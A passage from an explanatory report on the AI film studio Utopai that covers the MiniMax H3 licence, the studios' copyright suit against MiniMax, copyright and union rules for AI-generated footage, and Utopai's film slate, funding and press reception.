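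Revising a shot is a separate task. Artificial Analysis's editing board has prompts for changing the light, changing a person's movement and replacing speech, and evaluators compare how well models make the change while preserving the rest of the clip. The director wanted the first two kinds of change in shot 12. When H3 came out, it ranked first on this board, but Utopai's reported results all come from text-to-video, and further training may have improved or weakened H3's editing. The board now uses 217 clips with sound and no longer tests extending a scene, which Artificial Analysis considers adding footage rather than editing it.

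In a more useful test for film, testers could give Utopai X, H3 and Wan 3.0 the same approved pictures and a script for ten connected shots, then request a change to the fifth shot. Professional editors who didn't know which model was which would choose the sequence they would rather edit, and the testers would count the takes each model needed. With about 400 comparisons between two models, a 55% preference would fall just outside the margin of error. Each comparison would take an editor several minutes, which is one reason leaderboards use short clips.

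## Licence, copyright and labour questions

A distributor that buys a film usually wants proof that the producer has the right to sell it. For a film made with Utopai X, the proof has to cover the licence for the base model, the copyright in the footage, and the consent of anyone whose face or voice appears.

### What the H3 licence allows

MiniMax released H3's weights under its own MiniMax H3 Community License, which excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. Shinku pointed out the exclusion on the model's download page, in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* goes through the clauses as they stood on 5 August 2026. Atlas Cloud sells access to H3 on its own service, so it has a reason to stress the drawbacks of downloading the weights, but it quotes the clauses by number.

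If the Community License were Utopai's only permission, these terms would matter most:

| Term | Consequence for Utopai |
|---|---|
| No use of H3, or display of its outputs, in the excluded territories | It could not run the model in California or show the footage in a US cinema |
| Written authorisation above $20 million in yearly revenue | PAI's subscriptions alone had reached an annual rate of $11 million by June |
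| "MiniMax H3" displayed prominently in a commercial product's interface | PAI would have to credit the base model |
| No use of H3 or its outputs to improve other AI models | Takes from Utopai X could not help train a model with a different base |
| Safeguards against abuse and a channel for reporting it | Utopai would have to build and maintain both |

The rule on outputs is unusually broad. A company could generate an advertisement legally in Singapore and still have no right to show it in Berlin. The rule would block Utopai's sales to Germany, where ZDF Studios has bought rights, and to South Korea. Shabanov reports that Utopai bought the Seoul company Alquimista Media and then formed a joint venture, Utopai East, with 15 film and television projects in development.

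Post-training does not remove these limits. A developer owns the modified model it makes from H3, but Atlas Cloud reads the territorial terms as still applying to that developer and its users. The Community License's ban on improving other models also appears to forbid Utopai from using directors' choices between Utopai X takes (the preference pairs discussed earlier) to train a successor on another company's base model.

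The Decoder describes the $20 million threshold as a limit on company size, while Atlas Cloud describes it as a limit on revenue from a company's commercial products and services, which might include film sales. A Californian company needs separate permission at any size, so the difference matters little to it.

Utopai can ask MiniMax for a formal licence. In *Q&A About License*, MiniMax says it may authorise organisations in the excluded territories after reviewing their planned use of the model and their safeguards. In the discussion below the Q&A, however, a MiniMax representative told one user that anyone who applied would get access automatically. MiniMax also says its hosted service is available worldwide because it can filter what that service generates, but the hosted service is not enough for a company that wants to change the weights.

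The main change since August is that commercial licences for MiniMax H3 can also be bought through a reseller. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026), MiniMax gave that role on 30 August to Comfy, the company behind a popular program for running image and video models. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) offers the licences worldwide, with fine-tuning and full commercial rights to the outputs included. The annual Enterprise licence also includes undistilled weights, which might be easier to train further because the public version has its prompt strengthening built in.

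Comfy's licence would suit Utopai's own films better than it would suit PAI, because it excludes reselling the model, offering generation as a service and running a platform that routes work between models. PAI sells generation and routes work to outside models, so Utopai would probably need to negotiate terms with MiniMax directly.

Neither company has announced such an agreement, but companies often keep licence terms private, so this is not evidence of a breach. It is also reasonable to expect that Utopai has permission, since MiniMax invites US companies to apply, fal openly sells another model made from H3, and Artificial Analysis has named H3 as the base of Utopai X. A film buyer would still want to see a document covering the training, the use of the model in California, and the display of the footage in every country where the buyer holds rights. The buyer would also want to know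 whether a finished film stays licensed if Utopai and MiniMax later fall out.

### The studios' case against MiniMax

MiniMax says it excludes the United States because American AI rules are changing quickly and because of a lawsuit over its earlier video models. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed the suit, *Disney v. Minimax*, in a federal court in California on 16 September 2025. They accuse MiniMax of direct and secondary copyright infringement through its consumer video service, Hailuo AI. Direct infringement means copying or distributing protected work oneself, while secondary infringement means being responsible for someone else's copying, for example by encouraging it.

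The studios allege that MiniMax copied their films and series to develop the service. A short prompt was enough to get recognisable characters such as Darth Vader, Wonder Woman or the Minions, with Hailuo's branding on the picture. The studios also say that MiniMax used the Joker and Spider-Man in its advertising and ignored a request to stop. MiniMax already filtered out violence and nudity, so they argue it could have filtered out characters too.

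The MiniMax defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* reports that in April 2026 they called it "entirely artificial". The phrase may refer to the sample pictures, which the studios' lawyers had generated themselves. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises the defendants' three arguments for dismissal: that US courts had no authority over them, that the studios had not shown they owned copyright in the characters separately from the films, and that the theory of infringement was inadequate.

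Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected all three. On authority, he relied on an application to register the MiniMax trademark in the US. On the characters, he followed an earlier decision that copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the work it appears in. He found that the sample pictures were enough to make the infringement claim plausible, and that the advertising was enough to support the claim that MiniMax encouraged users to infringe. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) dates the ruling to 22 May. The surviving claims cover both training and outputs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026).

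MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes the judge's phrase "widespread, intentional acts" of infringement, which describes what the studios plausibly allege. At this stage a judge assumes the factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so MiniMax can still win. The case then moved into discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence that could include records of the training data.

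In August MiniMax told investors that it could not predict the outcome of its intellectual property cases or the possible damages. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows no money set aside for them. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. If the studios proved wilful infringement of 1,000 works, for example, the maximum would be $150 million. MiniMax could pay that, since it had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and raised about $2 billion more in July. An order restricting MiniMax's video models would affect Utopai more than damages of that size.

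### What it could mean for Utopai X

The studios sued MiniMax more than ten months before H3 came out, and Utopai is not a defendant. A verdict against MiniMax would not bind Utopai or prove which films MiniMax used to train H3. H3 could still become part of the case, because the studios object to the whole Hailuo service and MiniMax now offers H3 through it.

Utopai's clearest legal risk comes from what its model generates. If Utopai X generated a recognisable Darth Vader for a paying customer, Disney could sue without proving anything about the training data. *AI Copyright Showdown*, a note by the law firm Shumaker on a similar case against the image company Midjourney, says that such outputs may create liability even if courts decide that training is fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. A film with original characters carries much less of this risk than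 a service open to any subscriber.

Claims about the weights are harder to assess. Post-training starts from H3's weights, so if the studios showed that those weights contain copies of their films, they could argue that Utopai X's weights do too. Courts disagree about whether a model can count as a copy of its training data. In November 2025 England's High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. Utopai's best answer would be that it copied none of the films itself and that a model's weights do not store its training data.

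US courts have been fairly sympathetic to AI training. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* explains that judges in cases about text have found that training can be fair use when the outputs do not resemble the training material. The studios' emphasis on near-identical characters may weaken that defence. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model avoids such outputs should be in a better position.

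If the court ordered MiniMax to withdraw H3, Utopai's right to keep running its own copy would depend on the order and on any private agreement it has. The Community License does not warrant that H3 is free of infringement, and it requires users to defend MiniMax against claims arising from their own use. The licensor is Nanonoble, a Singapore company that the studios are also suing. A negotiated licence could give Utopai better protection, and a distributor would have good reason to ask for it.

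### Can PAI keep protected characters out?

PAI's block on protected characters and public figures also covers other copyrighted material. Shabanov says it works "at the workflow level", which suggests that software around the model checks the user's request, the reference pictures or the finished video. The model itself may still be able to draw a protected character.

A filter of this kind can easily block the words "Darth Vader", but it is less likely to catch a request for a tall villain in a black helmet who breathes loudly, or a photograph of a costume. The filter also has to check the expanded description that an agent writes, because the agent may add details the user never requested. The studios say that Hailuo's pictures often included costumes and accessories that the prompt didn't mention.

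A smaller problem is that logos can appear in generated video without being requested. According to Atlas Cloud, the prompt for one of MiniMax's own H3 demonstrations named a sportswear company's website as a style reference and came with a photograph of a shoe. The resulting video showed the company's logo and the name of a product line, although nobody had asked for a logo. Both may already have been in the photograph. Either way, someone has to check film footage for such logos, including on clothing in the background.

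MiniMax's automatic moderation does not solve this for Utopai because it runs on MiniMax's servers, and a company that runs the weights itself needs its own version. MiniMax also concedes that its filters can miss infringing material. Utopai described its block in March, six months before Utopai X, and has published no error rates for it. PAI also needs a way to make exceptions, because a block on public figures would otherwise interfere with projects like James Harden's short about his own beard.

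### Who owns generated footage

A film that infringes nobody's rights can still contain footage that nobody holds the copyright in. In January 2025, in the second part of its report on copyright and AI, the US Copyright Office said that people keep the copyright in what they create themselves, even if they use AI as a tool, but that copyright does not cover expression determined by the AI. The Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the output to count as its authors.

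Entering many prompts does not make someone the author of AI-generated material. In 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's AI-made picture unless he disclaimed the generated parts, even though he had entered at least 624 prompts. A director does not become the author of a take by picking it as the best of ten, but can be the author of a film's arrangement after choosing and arranging hundreds of takes, and the copyright covers that arrangement.

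In the earlier watchmaker film example, copyright would fully protect the writer's screenplay, including the dialogue and the plot as written. If an artist drew the watchmaker and PAI used the drawing as a reference, copyright would also protect whatever parts of the drawing are still recognisable in the footage. It would normally protect an editor's choice and order of shots and a composer's score. If PAI generated the watchmaker's face and coat from one sentence, copyright might not protect them at all.

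Pirating the whole film would infringe the copyright in the screenplay and the edit, but copying only shot 15, the empty workshop, might infringe nothing. This could be costly for a family film that depends on toy sales. If software designed the main character, a rival toymaker could argue that the design is free to copy.

The strongest argument for wider protection is that a PAI user not only writes prompts but also supplies pictures, fixes keyframes and requests particular revisions. The Office accepted that tools for changing selected parts of an image can give a person enough control over those parts, and it judges each case separately. Its main counterargument is that the model still determines most of what appears in a shot, such as the folds of a coat and the exact movement of a hand.

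PAI's stored history could help copyright applicants identify generated material, which they have to disclose and exclude from their claim if it is more than trivial. Doing this from memory would be difficult for 1,080 shots. A record of who drew each reference and what the editor changed would make the claim easier to support, but it would weaken the claim if it showed that an agent designed most of the characters.

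MiniMax claims no rights in H3's outputs under the Community License. A contract can determine who holds the rights in a shot, but it cannot create a copyright that the law does not recognise. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-made picture because of the user's choices of prompts and settings, so a Chinese customer such as Huace might hold copyright in China for footage that it could not protect in the United States.

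### What the union contracts require

The minimum terms that US film unions negotiate with producers bind only companies that have signed the contract. Producers often set up a separate company for each film, so one Utopai production could be covered while another is not.

The 2023 writers' and actors' contracts set the main rules on generative AI. The writers' contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June, so a film that starts production in late 2026 also has to account for any changes in the terms that followed.

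The writers' contract concerns text more than footage. Under it, AI cannot be a credited writer, and AI-generated text does not count as literary material, the category that determines writers' pay and credit. A company must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI, and it cannot require them to use AI software. PAI can break a screenplay into scenes and props without replacing the writer. The contract becomes more relevant when an agent rewrites lines to fit a plot change, such as the watchmaker leaving the letter on the bench. If a company hired a writer to revise that draft, it would have to disclose that the new lines came from AI.

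The actors' contract bears more directly on generated footage. It distinguishes digital replicas, which imitate a real performer, from synthetic performers, which look human but are not recognisable as anyone. For the watchmaker, the duties depend on how the crew makes him:

| How the crew makes the watchmaker | What the 2023 contract requires |
|---|---|
| Films an actor, then changes only the light | Normally no extra consent, because the performance stays substantially as recorded |
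| Films an actor, then generates a different gesture | Probably consent, unless an exception applies |
| Scans an actor, then generates new scenes with the scan | Specific consent, and pay for the days the actor would have worked |
| Builds a replica from an actor's old films | Consent and negotiated pay |
| Generates a new face in place of a human performer | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain |

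A producer who uses an invented face therefore needs no individual's consent but still has a duty to the union. Cecilia Shen's plan to make a film like *Cortés* with a few dozen people shows why actors care about this. A historical epic would normally employ large crowds of extras. Under the 2023 contract, producers cannot count digital copies of extras toward the minimum number they must hire. Producers reply that such a film might not get made at its traditional cost, in which case the extras would have no work to lose. That argument is stronger for an unfilmed epic than for a contemporary drama that a studio could afford to shoot.

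The Animation Guild's contract, which runs until July 2027, gives artists less control. A studio must give notice when it will require an artist to use generative AI, and the artist can ask for a consultation but has no general right to refuse. The contract is relevant to work like Utopai's animated feature, whose artists give feedback on PAI, according to 机器之心. An artist might reasonably want to know whether correcting a character also helps train the software to draw others.

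California law adds protection outside the unions. Since 2025, a contract clause that allows a digital replica to replace a performer's work has been unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. A separate law requires the estate's consent for most uses of a dead performer's replica in films and other audiovisual works.

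The safeguards that Utopai advertised in March cover likeness but not union terms. A filter for public figures offers little help to most working actors, because it may not recognise their faces. If a user uploads a photograph of an unknown actor as a character reference, PAI needs a record of the actor's consent, the uses it covers and the date it ends. PAI already attaches approvals to shots and designs, so it could store consent in the same way, but Utopai has not described such a feature.

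## Films, funding and reception, October to December 2026

Antonio Banderas joined *Cortés* in the title role in October 2026, making actors' consent a practical matter for Utopai. Webindia123's *Antonio Banderas to star in AI feature film 'Cortes'* (2026) reported the casting on 12 October, citing Variety. *Cortés* is one of three films and two series that Utopai plans to release in 2027. None of the five had come out by early December.

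Variety India's *Utopai Is Revolutionizing Storytelling as World’s Largest Independent AI-Native Film and TV* gives the fullest account of the slate. Its byline is "Partner Content", a label publications use for articles they run in cooperation with a company, often for payment. The article is a reasonable source for who is making each title, but a poor one for the work's quality.

| Title | Format | Main makers | Role of AI |
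|---|---|---|---|
| *Cortés* | Historical film | Nicholas Kazan (writer), Paul Mignot (director), Marco Weber (producer) | Making the large scale affordable |
| *Half Moon* | Live-action family drama | Hyo-joo Yang (writer and director), with German and Korean co-producers | Selected visual elements |
| *The Most Serious Fart* | Animated family film | Mike Bender (writer and director), Russell Hollander (producer) | A tool for human artists |
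| *Space Nation* | Science fiction series, eight episodes | Martin Weisz (director and co-writer), Vanessa Coifman (co-writer), Marco Weber (co-creator) | Not specified |
| *Journey to the West: The Lost 500 Years* | Animated series | Huace and Utopai | Main production method |

Although Utopai calls itself an AI-native studio, actors or human animators still do the central work in all three films.

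### The three films

The crew of *Cortés* will film actors and place them in digital surroundings, according to 爱范儿, which cites Forbes. With this method, software would supply most of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, while Banderas would perform on camera. Mignot is a French director, according to La Capital's *Antonio Banderas interpretará a Hernán Cortés en una película con IA* (2026).

The filming location is less clear. Variety India described a production based in Paris, with a shoot planned in Spain for September. In October, El Financiero's *Antonio Banderas conquistará México* (2026) and Libertad Digital's *Antonio Banderas dará vida a Hernán Cortés en un filme épico* (2026) both placed the production in Paris. The crew may have finished in Spain by then or dropped the Spanish shoot, which would be easier for a film with digital scenery.

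Utopai and Ex Machina Studios, Weber's company, are each paying half the cost of *Cortés*, according to *ИИ, индейцы и Антонио Бандерас* (2026), an article on the Russian site Фильм Про that draws on Variety's report. Utopai will sell the film in the United States, Canada, Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and Ex Machina will sell it in Europe, Latin America and Australia. Variety India says the film will have a wide release in 2027 but doesn't name a cinema distributor. Utopai Studios' page for the film still lists the release date as "To be announced".

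The project has also become smaller. The August 2025 plan was for two 100-minute films. That November, The Film Catalogue's *Utopai Studios x K5 International Promo* listed two 120-minute films, but the catalogue's separate sales listing, *Cortés*, has only one 120-minute film and includes animation among its genres. The October reports about Banderas also refer to one film. If Utopai has dropped the second part, it has less to sell than when it announced $110 million in sales.

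Sources also differ on who is directing *Cortés*. The sales agent K5 International's page for the film lists Banderas in the cast, but it lists Martin Weisz as director and Ex Machina as the only production company. Weisz directs *Space Nation*, and his name was already on the November 2025 listing, so the page is probably out of date about the director.

According to that listing, Utopai and K5 also booked a cinema for an hour on 12 November 2025, during the American Film Market, to show buyers footage from *Cortés* and *Space Nation*. Any AI footage shown came from older technology, since Utopai X was still ten months away.

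*Half Moon* is much closer to an ordinary film. It follows Yeri, a neglected girl, and her estranged aunt during a summer on a North Sea island. Several Chinese articles describe its director, Hyo-joo Yang, as a Silver Bear winner. She won that prize in 2010 for a short film, and *Half Moon* is her first feature, according to Ntim's *AI Studio Utopai to Co-Produce Silver Bear Winner Hyo-joo Yang's Debut Feature*. Utopai Studios is investing in and co-producing the film with In Good Company of Germany and Paper Barn Studios of Korea. Filming began in Germany in August.

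One of the film's scenes needed actors in open water at dusk, which is dangerous and leaves little time before the light goes. 复制人写手 writes that the crew filmed the performances in a swimming pool instead. PAI then removes the edges of the pool, extends the water and adjusts the light. This is the most specific description of PAI's use on any of these films.

The swimmers disturb the water, so ripples that start in the filmed pool have to continue into the generated sea, and the evening light has to match. Visual effects artists can already do this with other software, so the benefit depends on how much time and money PAI saves. 复制人写手 gives no figure for either. 机器之心 goes much further and treats *Half Moon* as proof that PAI can capture subtle emotion, which credits the software with the work of the actors and the director.

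*The Most Serious Fart* adapts Bender's 2023 children's book about Siegfried, a solemn fart who wants people to think better of flatulence. Bender got the idea after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, according to an article that Utopai Studios reprinted. The article describes AI "solely as a tool" for a team of human animators and illustrators. Chuck Dillon, who illustrated the book, is creative art director. The team also includes Joe Stillman, a co-writer of *Shrek*, and John Lee, who worked on *Coraline*. Their designs should be easier to copyright than AI-generated ones. 南阳新闻广播 reports a summer 2027 release, the most precise date for any of the five titles.

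### The two series and the rest of the slate

*Space Nation* follows young pilots who defend Earth against aliens. Ex Machina produces it, with Utopai and the Brazilian streaming service Globoplay as co-producers, and K5 handles worldwide distribution. Variety India reported that production was under way and would follow Hollywood union rules.

*Journey to the West: The Lost 500 Years* will test PAI most directly. Its story is an invented explanation of why the Monkey King, after five centuries trapped under a mountain, would protect a monk he has never met. Utopai holds the rights outside China. The series' makers describe it as AI-generated, so they cannot rely on filmed actors to keep the characters consistent. However, flaws are less noticeable in stylised animation than in live action, because viewers don't compare a drawn monkey with a real face.

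These five titles belong to a slate of 25 projects. More than 18 of the 25 came from Utopai's Korean and Japanese business, according to ContentAsia's *Utopai's Half Moon begins filming* (2026), so the size of the slate is a poor measure of how many productions PAI has made possible.

### What the films might cost

Forbes compared its estimate of less than $10 million for a production like *Cortés* with more than $250 million for blockbusters such as *The Odyssey*. The difference is at least 25-fold, but AI does not account for all of it. A blockbuster's budget also pays for expensive stars and filming in many places. The *Cortés* estimate was made in May, before the news about Banderas. A fair comparison would need two budgets for the same screenplay, one with built sets and hired crowds and one with generated ones.

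The savings would have to come from a smaller crew. Cecilia Shen expects a crew of 30 to 40, while a similar film made without AI would need hundreds or even thousands. Split among 35 people, the whole $10 million budget would come to about $286,000 each. That could pay for a year or more of skilled work per person, but the same budget must also cover a star, travel, equipment and music.

Generating ten takes of every second of a 120-minute film would cost roughly $100,000 at Utopai X's retail price, or 1% of the budget. The large savings would come from not building a city, not hiring thousands of extras and employing far fewer artists. Much of that saving would disappear if the generated shots needed extensive repair by hand.

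The schedules are weaker evidence. *Half Moon* started filming in August 2026, *Cortés* was in production by October, and both are planned for 2027. Utopai is giving its historical epic about as much time as its small family drama, which would be quick for an epic if the date holds. *The Most Serious Fart* could be better evidence, because large studios often spend several years on an animated feature. But without a production start date, even a release next summer would not show how much time AI saved.

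Utopai announced *Cortés* and *Space Nation* in August 2025, and 复制人写手 describes long discussions with the writers' and actors' unions before the projects could move forward. The schedule therefore depends partly on negotiations, which faster video generation doesn't shorten.

### The October funding round

On 24 October, 爱范儿 cited media reports that Utopai had agreed to raise $60 million at a valuation of $1 billion and was discussing another round at $2 billion to $3 billion. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, published that month, called the company a unicorn, meaning a private startup worth at least $1 billion. 爱范儿 does not name the investors in the $60 million round. Earlier backers include Tom Ryan, a former president of Paramount+, and Roland Emmerich, the director of *Independence Day*.

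In May, Forbes reported that Carmelo Anthony had invested at the same $1 billion valuation, and estimated his stake at $5 million. A valuation is the latest price paid per share times the total number of shares. Anthony's purchase would have covered about 0.5% of the company, which is a small basis for valuing all of it. The October investors would be paying $60 million for about 6%, so their round is stronger evidence that others accept the price. It is unclear whether the $60 million includes Anthony's money.

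Investors are paying mostly for future growth. Forbes estimated Utopai's 2025 revenue at less than $50 million, so its valuation is more than 20 times that year's revenue. The valuation is also about 91 times PAI's annual recurring revenue in the spring.

The $60 million in new funding would pay for six productions at $10 million each. Utopai has 25 projects, so sales before completion and partners such as Ex Machina are important to its plan.

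Utopai had earlier announced plans for a Korean venture with the technology company Stock Farm Road. An article reprinted by Utopai Studios cited sources close to the company who put the investment in the "multibillion-dollar" range, but it did not give the terms. Utopai had absorbed the venture into the main company by the time *Half Moon* began filming. The October round equals 3% of $2 billion, the least that "multibillion" could mean, so it would be unwise to count the earlier figure as money Utopai has.

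Other companies in AI video have also raised money:

| Company | Business | Round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Video models and tools | $315 million, February 2026 | $5.3 billion |
| Moonvalley | Video model, and parent of the film studio Asteria | $84 million, summer 2025 | Not given |
| Utopai | Film studio, production software and video model | $60 million, October 2026 | $1 billion |
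| Wonder Studios | AI film studio | $12 million, 2025 | Not given |

The Runway figures come from Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026), and the Moonvalley figures come from Forbes. Briefly's *See the pitch deck this AI studio used to raise $12 million* covers Wonder and reports that most of the 65 or more AI studios founded since 2022 are small and self-funded. Utopai is therefore unusually well funded for an AI film studio, though much smaller than Runway.

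Utopai's competition is also growing. The Information linked Utopai's funding round to a wider revival in AI video that included a higher valuation for the startup Higgsfield. In the same article, it reported that Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks, was starting an AI film company with the former head of OpenAI's Sora app. The company would combine experience in Hollywood and AI products, as Utopai tries to do.

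### Do Utopai's productions give it better training data?

Investors might value Utopai above an ordinary film company if its productions steadily improved its software. 机器之心 makes the fullest case for this. It argues that most model developers train on public data and standard tasks, whereas Utopai's artists work alongside its engineers and tell them which shots work, which suit the story and what needs changing. The engineers use that feedback to improve the models and agents, which then help with the next production. Rivals could match the quality of a model, but Utopai's knowledge of production would keep growing.

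The argument is sensible, but the launch of Utopai X is poor evidence for it. Voters had compared its videos with others by 30 September. *Half Moon* had begun filming only in August, and the shoot for *Cortés* was due to start in September, so neither film can have supplied many reviewed takes in time. Artists on *The Most Serious Fart* may have given useful feedback on character designs, and Utopai could also learn from PAI's customers and its short projects. No published comparison shows how much any of this improved the model.

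The slate also limits the amount of feedback on generated footage. *Half Moon* uses PAI for selected elements, and people shoot and edit the rest in the usual way. Projects still in development produce scripts and concept art, but few finished shots. *Journey to the West* could yield much more feedback, because its makers have to accept or reject generated footage throughout.

A rival could buy some of the same information by paying professional editors to judge pairs of takes. The earlier example of a film with 1,080 shots and two rejected takes for each produced 2,160 preference pairs. If editors were paid $100 an hour and each judged 20 pairs an hour, the same number of judgments would cost $10,800. If they also watched the neighbouring shots and explained their choices, they might manage only five pairs an hour, which would raise the cost to $43,200. Both sums are less than 0.1% of a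 $60 million funding round.

The full history of a production, with every script change, rejected design and final edit, would be harder to buy. Some competitors can collect that too. Netflix makes its own films and series and bought InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking toolkit, for as much as $600 million. Moonvalley has its own model and a film studio, and Runway has a partnership with Lionsgate. Large studios also have records from films they finished decades ago, although old contracts may prohibit using the material for training.

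Utopai's advantage, if it has one, is that PAI can record these decisions in a consistent form while people work. Utopai may still need permission to train on those records, because other companies share the rights in *Cortés*, *Half Moon* and *Journey to the West*.

The company could test its argument by comparing takes per approved shot before and after a round of training. Using the same shots for both versions would matter, since a crew also gets better with practice. An eight-episode series like *Space Nation* would provide plenty of shots.

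Utopai hired Hans Ku, a former Disney AI executive, as chief product officer, according to C21Media's *Utopai hires Disney AI and engineering exec Hans Ku* (2026). He is now partly responsible for making the feedback useful. 爱范儿 reported on 3 November in *前迪士尼 AI 高管出任 CPO，Utopai Studios 技术布局再提速* (2026) that Ku oversees product, engineering, research and business development. He can therefore decide both what filmmakers need and what the researchers work on.

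### Reception before release

Critics cannot yet review any of the five titles, so most published reactions concern Utopai's plans. Of those who have reacted, broadcasters have committed the most money. Forbes reported that Ex Machina had sold some international rights at the going rate for work made without AI, and 爱范儿 connects those sales to *Space Nation*. The income depends on delivery of the finished series.

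Filmmakers who work with Utopai are hopeful. In the announcement of *Cortés*, which Forbes quotes, Kazan said that the project had always been "too big, too expensive". On Utopai's page, he describes the film as one story of the conquest among many. Bryn Mooser, the founder of Asteria, a competing studio, was less enthusiastic about the sector as a whole. He told Forbes that the real question was which companies would survive in the long run, a question that also applies to Asteria.

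The press has been divided. Creative Bloq's *An AI startup just became a film studio* welcomed Utopai's move into production in 2025 as a way to film scripts that would otherwise go unproduced. Фильм Про was sarcastic about *Cortés*, calling Ex Machina a dodgy outfit and dismissing the executives' praise for the film as standard studio talk with a tech flavor. Both companies promise an "ethical integration" of AI in Diario de Cultura's *Antonio Banderas interpretará a Hernán Cortés en una superproducción sobre la conquista* (2026), but the phrase will remain vague until they explain what they changed in the actors' performances and how they paid for it.

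Headlines also gave different impressions of how much of *Cortés* will be made with AI. Webindia123 called it an "AI feature film", and El Financiero called it a film created with AI. Libertad Digital described it as an epic that will *also* use AI, which fits the production plan best.

机器之心, 南阳新闻广播 and 复制人写手 all credit Variety with calling Utopai the world's largest independent AI-native film studio. The phrase comes from the partner article, as 爱范儿 noted on 3 October. Three weeks later, 爱范儿's funding report used almost the same description in its headline without a source, and treated the possible $110 million in sales as already earned. Variety India does not explain how it measures size, though it mentions the $1 billion valuation, which comes from Forbes.

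爱范儿 also writes that Utopai was the first AI film company to join the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions. Unions admit workers rather than companies, so this presumably means Utopai signed their contracts. Signing would be a real commitment, but it would not mean that union members approve of the films.

There is even less evidence about audiences. In May, Forbes wrote that nobody had yet made a commercially viable AI production as long as a feature or a television episode. Shen says she meets less resistance abroad, and Forbes gives Indonesia, Malaysia and Colombia as examples of countries that want more local films than they can afford. Her impression comes from potential PAI customers, who may be keener than audiences.

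The company's strongest festival success is *Bedford Park*, a drama by Stephanie Ahn that Utopai's Asian team helped produce. 复制人写手 reports that it won a special jury award for a first feature at Sundance in 2026 and that Sony Pictures Classics bought the worldwide rights. The film was finished before Utopai released PAI in March, so its success reflects the judgment of the Korean producers who joined the company much more than the capabilities of Utopai's software.
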